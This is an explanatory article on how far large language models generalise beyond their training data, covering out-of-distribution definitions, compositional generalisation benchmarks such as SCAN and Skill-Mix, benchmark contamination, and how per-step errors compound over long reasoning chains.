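# How far large language models generalise beyond their training data by recombining what they know

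## What it means to be outside the training data

A large language model produces text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Its developers train it by fitting a very large network of adjustable numbers to existing text, much of it from the web. The trained model can often solve problems that don't appear in that text. A common explanation is that it combines pieces that do appear there, such as a sorting routine from one program and a date format from another. Researchers disagree about how far models can generalise this way. To measure it, they first have to define when a task is outside the training data.

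### How a model learns and answers

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program chooses a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

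Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of a real document, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to make the true token slightly more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this on a smaller set of worked examples, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at problems, and the algorithm reinforces whatever produced the successful ones. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since every written token becomes input, later forward passes can use partial results written earlier.

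The program usually picks tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, contrast this with a stricter measure that requires success on every attempt. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is about 94%, but it solves only about 6% of the problems on all four attempts.

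### A model whose training set is fully known

Hardly anyone outside the company can inspect a large commercial model's training data, but a toy model avoids this problem. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch only on solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Its vocabulary has 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop that marks a solved board. Each training "sentence" gives the starting board in 16 tokens, then the tile that moves at each step. Bhatia drew a million starting boards at random, solved each one with a conventional algorithm (the "teacher"), and trained the model to predict the next token of those solutions.

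Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 fresh random boards. It solved 2,998, and on 2,996 it played exactly the teacher's moves. Memory of particular boards can't explain this, because the puzzle has over ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them. But the model failed on a board one move from its solution and on a board that was already solved, where the only correct output is the full stop. In both cases it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It gave its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

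Random boards are well scrambled, which explains the pattern. Most take at least 30 moves to solve even with perfect play, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. A million random draws will probably include no such board. The chance that they include the solved board is about one in ten million.

The *training distribution* is the range of examples a model learned from and how often each kind occurred. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is absent from that distribution or very rare in it; otherwise it is in-distribution. An input can be new to the model and still be in-distribution. All 3,000 test boards were almost certainly new to Bhatia's model, but they were in-distribution because Bhatia drew them in the same way as the training boards.

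Whether an input is OOD depends on the form in which the model receives it. In Bhatia's set-up, every training solution passes through a board one move from the end and finishes on the solved board, so in one sense these positions occurred a million times in training. But they occurred only at the end of a long list of moves, and were never spelled out as starting boards.

### Absent and rare inputs

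The definition covers two cases that differ in what training can do about them. Training and testing both score a model by its average error over the distribution. An input that never occurs in the distribution has no weight in that average, so the model's response to it doesn't affect the score.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a model on an artificial language in which every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" is impossible in this language because no a may follow a b, but a model can still follow the other rule by adding two b's to make the numbers equal. Their model did so for 43.7% of impossible prompts. They then trained two more models, one with extra examples that encouraged the rule and one with examples that undermined it. All three models reached the same minimal test error but behaved very differently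 on the impossible prompts. A good test score therefore doesn't guarantee how a model will behave on inputs absent from its training data, though the 43.7% result shows that it won't necessarily fail on them.

For rare inputs the guarantee is almost as weak. Reizinger and colleagues prove that two models can have practically indistinguishable average error even though one has an ability on some very improbable prompts that the other lacks. The practical difference is that more random data can supply rare inputs. A hundred million random boards would give Bhatia's model about 33 starting boards within 20 moves of the solution, but would almost certainly not include the solved board, which would have to be added deliberately.

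### Interpolation and extrapolation

An older attempt to define the boundary of the training data uses geometry. Each example, represented as a list of numbers, is a point in space. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all these points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Interpolation means making predictions for points inside the hull, and extrapolation means making them for points outside it. People often say that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

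*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape containing every training point, can't by itself separate what is inside the data from what is outside. If you join up all but one of a set of points on a circle, the one left out lies outside the resulting polygon. In many dimensions nearly all data are like that, because the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion when d is 100.

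The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent an image and kept just 30, chosen at random. Only about 1% of new ImageNet photographs then fell inside the hull of the training photographs. On this definition, image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time, yet they work well, so knowing that a classifier is extrapolating doesn't help predict whether it will succeed.

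François Chollet replies that the hull is the wrong shape for defining interpolation. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), he and Matthew Watson start from the *manifold hypothesis*, the idea that natural data occupy a thin, smooth, curved surface within the space of all possible inputs. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually doesn't produce a digit, but a path of small changes connects the two through images that all look like digits. For Chollet, the relevant kind of interpolation follows that path, which a network can do once it has learned the surface. The book calls the result local generalisation, meaning generalisation to inputs very close to those the network has seen. Balestriero and colleagues had tried curved surfaces, even a one-dimensional curve, and found that they didn't help, but they still used the straight-edged hull that Chollet rejects, so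 much of the dispute is about what "interpolation" means.

Neither side's definition works for text. The simplest way to turn text into numbers is to give every possible token at every position its own slot, with a 1 if the token is there and a 0 if it isn't. Every text is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues use cube corners as an example of data in which every point is an extrapolation. By that standard, every unseen board is an extrapolation, including both the 2,998 that Bhatia's model solved and the one-move board that it didn't.

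Chollet's surface has the opposite problem, since it needs points in between. No board lies halfway between two boards, and swapping two numbered tiles of a solvable board always makes it unsolvable. The smooth surface might instead be inside the network, in the numbers it computes from the text. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the lists of numbers that represent single tokens as they enter a model. In all four open models they examined, including GPT-2, the number of dimensions around a token varied too much from token to token for a smooth surface. Their result covers only these inputs. The numbers for whole sentences, deeper in the network, might still form something smoother, but until someone maps it, we can't use "interpolation" to sort texts into near and far.

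### Larger instances, new combinations, new approaches

A task can be new to a model in three ways. It may be a larger instance of a familiar task, which tests *length generalisation*. It may require skills that never occurred together in training, which tests *compositional generalisation*; a skill here is an operation the model can already carry out in isolation. Or it may need an approach unlike any the model has practised, which tests *transformative generalisation*. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three categories for its mathematics problems. In a length problem, a model that has counted rectangles in an octagon is given a twelve-sided figure. In a compositional problem, a model that has practised finding common divisors of integers and roots of polynomials has to find the common divisor of two polynomials. In a transformative problem, a model that has counted words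 by listing cases is given a problem where it works better to count too many and subtract the excess.

The line between what is inside and outside the training data is not always clear. For example, if a model has trained on products of two 6-digit numbers, it is debatable whether multiplying two 7-digit numbers is a new task.

The exact text of the 7-digit question is missing from the training data, but so is the text of nearly all 6-digit questions. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of 6-digit numbers, and a million training examples would cover about one pair in 810,000. The 7-digit question is OOD by the definition above because the training data contains no 7-digit questions at all.

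The procedure for multiplying two seven-digit numbers is hardly different from the one for six-digit numbers. Schoolbook multiplication uses the same times table but needs 49 single-digit products instead of 36, and a middle column can contain seven products to add up instead of at most six. More of the work also has to be kept for later. University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* singles out this need to carry digits and hold on to partial products. Solved this way, the problem is a larger instance of a familiar one. It becomes a new combination of known skills if each number is split into its first digit and the remaining six, because the answer then comes from one product of the familiar six-digit size, three easier ones, some shifting and some addition.

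Both descriptions are correct. Which one fits a particular model depends on what that model learned, and the training data alone don't reveal that. The question isn't transformative on either reading, because long multiplication is enough to answer it. A sensible answer is that the input is outside the training distribution but the method is inside it. Many disputed cases are of this type.

### Why "outside" is hard to establish

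Bhatia could count boards, but nobody can confidently do the equivalent for a model trained on most of the public web. *OODBench* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, calls the boundary "ill-defined" for data on this scale. The older method of testing a model on a category missing from its training set assumes a closed list of categories. Even someone with access to the data would have to decide what counts as novel. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) asks whether a text is novel simply because it doesn't appear word for word in the training data, and finds no agreed notion of novelty that would settle the question.

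When problems from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model's score partly reflects earlier exposure. Developers filter for contamination, mostly by searching for matching strings. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked instead for semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same problem in other words or other code. They could do this because the training data of the model Olmo 3 is public. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the data from later stages, and used a second model to judge the closest matches. They found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. None of the standard filters removed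 more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Such exposure raises scores even on problems that have no duplicates in the training data. The team split a reasoning benchmark called MuSR in two and mixed duplicates of one half into training data at the rate they had estimated for real corpora, or four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 examples. Models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. However, the team's broad definition of a duplicate includes training items that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea. Finding such an item for every beginner's Python exercise shows little more than that beginner's Python is in the training distribution. This undercuts any claim that the exercises are novel, but it does not show that the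 model recites stored answers.

People without access to a model's training data tend to infer the data's boundary from the model's failures. On the podcast *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard, an AI researcher, describes models that go from clever to hopeless mid-conversation, and concludes each time that "I fell outside the training data distribution". He may well be right, but the reasoning is circular, because the failure is the only evidence of the boundary. Models can also fail well inside their distribution, as Bhatia's did on two ordinary random boards.

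Researchers have three usual ways around the difficulty. The cleanest is to invent a small world and train a model from scratch inside it, as Bhatia did. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo is certain to be OOD. But the model is tiny and its world is narrow, and a large model trained on more varied data may behave differently.

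Other researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on separate skills and reserve every problem that combines two of them for the test. This controls only the fine-tuning data, and the combinations may still have appeared in the pretraining data.

The easiest way to create new test problems is to change the numbers, the names or one of the rules in known ones. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, build families of four related prompts from a single seed. The strength of the test depends on what changes. Changing only the names produces a semantic duplicate of the original, and the model may have trained on dozens of those. Changing a rule makes a stronger test, provided the old solution no longer works.

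## Solving new combinations of known parts

Suppose a model can sort a list and convert dates between formats, but its training data never combined the two tasks. Asking it to sort a list of dates written in different formats would then test compositional generalisation.

### What counts as a new combination

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, define compositional generalisation exactly. They start with M known parts, called modules, and a fixed rule that turns any choice of up to K modules into a task. The number of tasks grows exponentially with K. Sixteen modules taken three at a time give 560 combinations, and 32 modules taken six at a time give 906,192. A model generalises compositionally if there is a training set in which the number of distinct tasks grows more slowly than exponentially with K, and every version of the model with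 the lowest possible error on those tasks also has the lowest possible error on the full set of tasks.

The limit on the training set rules out memorising, because a model that stores a separate answer for each combination would need every combination in its training data. The combining rule also has to be short compared with the number of tasks. A language made up entirely of idioms would fail this requirement, since you can't work out an idiom's meaning from its parts.

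Sorting 50 dates after training on lists of ten would test length generalisation instead. Learning a new skill is also different, because a model can't learn date conversion by recombining what it knows if no training example contains it. Some of the best-known tests mix these demands.

### The systematicity argument

The classic case against neural networks is older than language models. It was aimed at connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argue roughly as follows:

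1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can understand "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, but native speakers are never in that position.
2. Systematicity needs structured symbols. The two thoughts go together because they contain the same parts in a different order, and each part means about the same thing in both. Mental processes must also respond to the order.
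3. Neural networks lack such symbols. A network could have a unit that stands for John loving the girl and no unit for the reverse, and nothing in its design prevents this.
4. A network can implement a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits do. But then the symbols explain the thinking, and the network is only the hardware.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind isn't a neural network at the level where thinking happens. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, puts the challenge as a dilemma: connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and it offers no alternative to symbols if it explains systematicity by implementing them.

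Fodor and McLaughlin accepted in 1990 that training can produce a network that behaves systematically. But they argued that training can just as well produce one that recognises "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", and that the architecture therefore doesn't explain why people are always systematic.

Some critics rejected the third premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to represent structure inside networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other replies, including David Chalmers's argument that the reasoning would apply even to networks that implement a symbolic system. By the same reasoning, human thought couldn't be systematic either, since the brain is a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt networks that implement symbolic systems, so Chalmers's objection must be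 that their premises don't justify the exemption.

Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley replied that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". This seems the most damaging reply, because it means that something besides the architecture must explain systematicity. For a trained network, the obvious candidate is the training data. Kent Johnson went further and called the whole debate misguided, arguing that attempts to define systematicity precisely end up either trivial or false.

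Hadley also separated grades of systematicity, which made the dispute easier to test. At the weakest grade, a network handles new sentences made of familiar words. At the strong grade, it handles "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a training sentence. A further grade requires it to get the meaning right as well as the grammar. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that these grades all test behaviour, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about internal representations, so a perfect score wouldn't refute it.

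### Tests in small artificial languages

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a benchmark called SCAN to test whether networks can solve new combinations of known parts. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, chosen from six. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

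| Commands in the test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The random test shows that the networks could recombine familiar pieces after seeing few examples. One network trained on just 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. The test with longer action sequences measures length generalisation as much as composition. The "jump" test is the closest to Hadley's strong grade. Lake and Baroni compare it to learning a made-up verb, "to dax", and immediately being able to "dax twice".

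The networks did so much better on "turn left" because they had seen its action in many contexts, since commands like "walk left" also require a left turn. They had seen the jump action only after the bare command "jump". Inside one network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while the representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command.

Even the network that did well on "turn left" made a mistake that a person who had learned the rule wouldn't make. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

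It's debatable whether the "jump" test is fair. In the training data "jump" only appears by itself, so a network that treats it as a word that stands alone has learned a real regularity. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains the failure this way, and its redesigned network did substantially better. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation.

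CFQ, a later benchmark, tests whether models can turn English questions into database queries. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that more training data helped, but new combinations stayed hard at every training size. According to *The AI Compositionality Debate*, many models based on the transformer, the design behind current language models, later reached good or even perfect accuracy on such tests. Researchers achieved this by adjusting the design or adding training examples that bring out the structure.

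In 2023, Lake and Baroni returned to the problem with a different kind of training, called meta-learning. They trained a transformer on a long series of small composition tasks, each with its own meanings for a handful of made-up words. In each task, the network saw a few worked examples and then had to interpret a new combination. Memorising the meanings didn't help because they kept changing, but the network could carry over its practice at working out the parts and combining them. This training closed much of the gap.

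Two later papers dispute how much it achieved. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) gives several examples of the trained network still failing to compose reliably. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports that the network can fail even on tasks like those in training, has trouble with different grammars, and is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, such as which symbols stand for which words. The 2026 paper also repeats the 1990 complaint that nothing in the method guarantees systematic behaviour or explains it when it appears. The behavioural failures matter more than this complaint for judging how far a model can generalise. They suggest that the network learned to compose only within a particular style of task.

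### More combinations than texts

SCAN works because the models' training data is fully known. For models trained on the web, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses a counting argument instead. It draws on 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. In each test, the model is given k randomly chosen skills and a random topic, and must write a short text on the topic that illustrates every skill. The text may have at most k−1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to illustrate more than one skill.

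One hundred skills can form 75,287,520 sets of five. Pairing each set with each of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion prompts, and using sets of six gives about 119 billion. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains at most 50 billion sentences. That is fewer than the number of six-skill prompts but more than the number of five-skill prompts. For five skills, the count alone therefore doesn't show that any prompts are new, and the argument also depends on the skills being rare.

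After removing 17 common skills, Yu and colleagues estimate that the average skill has a frequency of at most 1.44% in the text, and the average topic at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of matching passages for one five-skill prompt is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of the five-skill prompts have a match in the collection. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, earned full marks on 12% of them. Even if it succeeded on every prompt that had a match, the other five percentage points, more than a third of its successes, must come from new combinations. With six skills, the expected number of matches drops to 0.001 while GPT-4's score was 8%, so nearly all of those successes must be new combinations.

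Those scores come from the strictest version of the test, in which a skill also earned no credit if the text named it. In the standard version, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of prompts with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, fell from 53% with two skills to 8% with four. Each figure is based on the best of three attempts. GPT-4 also did the grading, which is not ideal, but in a small trial the human graders differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4.

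The counting argument has some weak points. GPT-4's training data is secret and may be much larger than RedPajama. If it were ten times larger, the five-skill result would no longer hold, because the 0.7 expected matches could explain a 12% score. The six-skill result would still hold. Yu and colleagues also checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills. If some skills tend to occur together, as rhetorical devices might, matches would be more common than the formula predicts.

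A more basic objection is that a rare combination may still be close to a common one. The same estimates allow for about 31 passages that use all five skills on some topic, and about 24 that use four of the five on the required topic. A model could therefore produce a new text by making one change to a passage in its training data. Skill-Mix is good evidence that GPT-4 did more than repeat stored text, but it doesn't show how far its answers had to depart from that text.

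### Problems that depend on each other

The skills in Skill-Mix are also fairly independent, so a weak metaphor doesn't make the syllogism beside it invalid. In most reasoning, however, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so an early error can make later steps wrong.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* with GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems. Their version, Compositional GSM, joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In the first problem of one pair, there are 27 unicorns left in the world. A third of them are in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so there are six female Scottish unicorns. In the second problem, six is the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches. His locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's,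 so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second ones should solve about 81% of the pairs, if joining them adds no difficulty. Most models solved fewer than this. GPT-4o fell short by only 1.1 percentage points, but the cheaper GPT-4o mini fell short by 14.2, even though both score above 90% on single problems. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, fell short by 37.3 points. Specialised training didn't eliminate the shortfall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model built for mathematics, solved over 80% of a set of high-school competition problems but under 60% of these grade-school pairs.

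Hosseini and colleagues found two causes of the shortfall. Some models got the first problem wrong more often when a second one followed it, although the second has no bearing on the first. Many also failed the second problem after solving the first correctly, even though they had written out their reasoning and could use the first answer from the text. Models don't have this help on two-fact questions that they must answer without written steps. Leaked test questions don't explain the shortfall, since most models did about as well on second problems with a changed number as on the originals.

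These results are for 2024 models, and there don't seem to be published scores on the same pairs for the leading models of 2026. Those models probably have no noticeable gap, because GPT-4o had almost none in 2024 and the best models have since become much stronger at mathematics. The results for small models are probably more useful, because they show that two models can score about the same on single problems but very differently when the problems are joined.

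A model sometimes has two skills but fails to use both when a task requires them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models prompts in which one symbol meant "replace each word with its opposite" and another meant "swap the two words". A query with both symbols required both operations, so "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". Adding examples of the combined task improved accuracy on these queries, but adding examples of the single operations usually lowered it, because the models became more likely to perform just one operation. Showing intermediate steps in the combined examples didn't reliably help. Accuracy did improve when Liu and colleagues rewrote each single-operation example as a combined example with a step missing, which showed the model where that operation fit in the combined task.

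### Which combinations the training data must cover

Neither architecture guarantees systematicity, so some of it has to come from the training data. Redhardt and colleagues studied when this happens, using artificial tasks that each add several modules together, where a module is a small set of network weights. They trained plain feedforward networks, which have no special mechanism for composition, on some combinations of modules and tested them on the rest.

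Larger networks generalised better, as did networks trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, large enough networks predicted the unseen combinations almost perfectly, even when a few examples were the only description of the task. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially many. They do not prove that training will find such a network.

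The results depended on which combinations the training data included:

- Every module has to appear somewhere in training. A network can't combine a part it has never seen.
- No group of modules may appear only apart from the rest. If modules A and B combine only with each other, and C and D only with each other, several different underlying rules fit the training data equally well, and these rules can disagree about A with C.
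- Modules that appear only rarely hurt generalisation. It does no harm if a few modules are especially common, as long as the others appear often enough.

SCAN's "jump" test seems to violate the second condition, since "jump" occurs in training only by itself. Lake and Baroni tried the remedy years before anyone had stated the condition in this form, adding a few combined "jump" commands to the training set while keeping "jump" at 10% of what the network saw. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with eight different combinations, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The network saw "jump" equally often each time, so the improvement must have come from the greater variety of combinations.

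Experiments with images support the same conclusion. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour, and held back some pairings. More pictures of the same pairings didn't help with the held-back ones, but more shapes, colours and pairings did. With enough variety, a network came to represent a picture as the sum of one list of numbers for the shape and another for the colour. Uselis and colleagues prove that once a network represents pictures this way, two pairings for each shape and each colour are enough for it to handle all the others.

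These findings also bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks lack structured symbols. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, a linear formula could recover the modules from a network's internal activity when the network succeeded on new combinations. The formula did worse when the network failed, even if the input had listed the modules explicitly. So networks can learn something like the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn said they lacked. Defenders of the claim can still correctly reply that this depends on the data.

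These conditions are hard to apply to language models because nobody has a list of the modules behind ordinary text. Uselis and colleagues found that many pairings of common adjectives and nouns are rare or, like "melted apple", missing even in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. In their tests, models pretrained on large image collections did better than chance on new pairings but were far from perfect.

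## Counting steps, and why accuracy falls as they add up

People use the word "steps" to describe both how new a task is to a model and how long the task is. When a task is three steps away from anything in the training data, the steps are changes, such as a different rule, an unfamiliar format or a skill the model has never needed. The number of such changes is the *distance*. When a calculation takes 300 steps, the steps are operations that depend on one another, and their number is the *chain length*.

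A binary search tree shows the difference. It stores numbers so that a program can find them quickly. Each number has room for a branch on its left, which holds only smaller numbers, and a branch on its right, which holds only larger ones. To insert a new number, you start at the top and go left or right after each comparison until you reach an empty place. Suppose a model has practised this a great deal but has never sorted anything that has two coordinates:

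| | Short chain | Long chain |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | Insert one number into a small tree | Insert 300 numbers, one after another |
| Far from the training data | Insert one map point into a tree that compares longitude at one level and latitude at the next | Insert 300 map points into such a tree |

Programmers call the tree for map points a KD-tree. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses KD-trees to test models on skills that their fine-tuning didn't cover. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model failed on a task that was short but far from its training data. The board needed only one move, but the nearest starting board in the training set was probably more than 20 moves away.

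A model that has learned a rule can still fail on a long, familiar task because small errors add up. If it gets 1% of insertions into a tree wrong, it will insert 10 numbers without a mistake 90% of the time, but 300 only 5% of the time. This drop could be mistaken for a failure to handle novelty, as if the model had memorised small trees without learning the rule.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have misread failures in this way. One of its examples is Shojaee and colleagues (2025), who concluded that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking" because they eventually fail as a task gets longer. Those models had followed a correct plan for many steps before they failed, so they evidently had the knowledge they needed.

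To isolate the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the open models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct for 15 turns less than half the time.

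So length alone can cause failure. But a model can also fail on a long task because the steps lead it into situations that were rare in its training data.

### Drawing a task as a graph

He and colleagues offer a way to count the steps in a task. They draw a node for each use of a skill, and an edge from one node to another wherever the later operation needs the earlier one's result. The drawing is called a dependency graph. Building a search tree from the numbers 1, 2 and 3 uses one skill, insertion, three times:

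1. Insert 1 into the empty tree. It goes at the top.
2. Insert 2. It is larger than 1, so it goes to the right of 1.
3. Insert 3. It is larger than 1 and larger than 2, so it goes to the right of 2.

The dependency graph has three nodes in a row, joined by two edges. An edge runs from "insert 1" to "insert 2" because the correct position for the 2 depends on what the tree already contains.

He and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, the task repeats a single skill, as in this example, and the model only has to apply it correctly at every step.

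At the middle level, the model also has to switch between skills, applying each one to a tree that the other has changed. One of their examples is to insert 5, 2 and 8, delete 2, and then insert 3. The final tree has 5 at the top, 3 on its left and 8 on its right. A model that lost track of the deletion would put the 3 under the 2 that should have been removed.

At the highest level, the graph has branches that merge. Suppose a model adds 4, 7, 1 and 6 by summing each half of the list first. It computes 4 + 7 = 11 and 1 + 6 = 7, and then 11 + 7 = 18. It can do the first two sums in either order because neither depends on the other. But the last sum needs both results, so the model has to go back for the earlier one, whereas in a simple chain the latest result is always enough.

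The longest path through this graph has only two nodes, but all three sums have to be right. To predict accuracy, we therefore have to count every node the answer depends on.

We can choose what counts as a step. Inserting the 3 took two comparisons, and we could count comparisons instead of insertions. The chain would then have more steps, each with a smaller chance of error. So a claim that a model can manage 100 steps means little until we know what one step contains.

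### From per-step accuracy to a horizon

Let p be the *per-step accuracy*, the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. If p is the same at every step, the model gets two steps right with probability p × p, and N steps right with probability

success = p^N.

This is the geometric model. The *50% horizon* is the chain length at which success falls to one half. Setting p^N equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln p = ln 0.5, so

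50% horizon = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon | 90% horizon | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 1 step | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 10 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 105 steps | 90% |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula and point out that single-step tests don't show this effect. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on such a test but makes the horizon about ten times as long.

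The formula fits some data well. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks with 5 to 50 steps and estimated one value of p for each model on each task. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in accuracy on two of the three tasks: following changes to a small grid and tracking the values of seven variables. On the third task, about alliances and rivalries among ten agents, accuracy was so low beyond five steps that there was hardly a curve to fit.

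### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a much bleaker conclusion from the same formula. He called autoregressive language models "doomed" on a slide he showed in a debate in March 2023. These models generate each token from the tokens before it.

LeCun explained the argument in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Each token has some chance of taking the text out of the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption", the chance that the answer stays reasonable shrinks exponentially as it gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token answer would be right only 0.7% of the time.

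In the same interview, he also argued that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest form a very long tail, and the possible prompts vastly outnumber those in training. This could be true even if errors never compounded.

Current models often write correct answers that are thousands of tokens long. For a 5,000-token answer to be right half the time, the formula requires an error rate of about 0.014% per token. Either the error rate is that low, or the formula doesn't hold for individual tokens.

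One reply is that most tokens shouldn't count as steps. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. They cite a study in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended substantially on distant context. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the other 910 are always right. The text is then right 40% of the time, whereas with a 1% error rate on every token it would be right 0.004% of the time.

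Arbuzov and colleagues go further, proposing that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, in which case accuracy wouldn't fall exponentially. They haven't fitted this to data, and if key tokens make up 9% of a text whatever its length, accuracy still falls exponentially, only about 11 times more slowly. A task with 300 insertions also has at least 300 places where a wrong decision matters. Their argument is a good reason not to count tokens as steps, but it doesn't undermine p^N for chains of operations.

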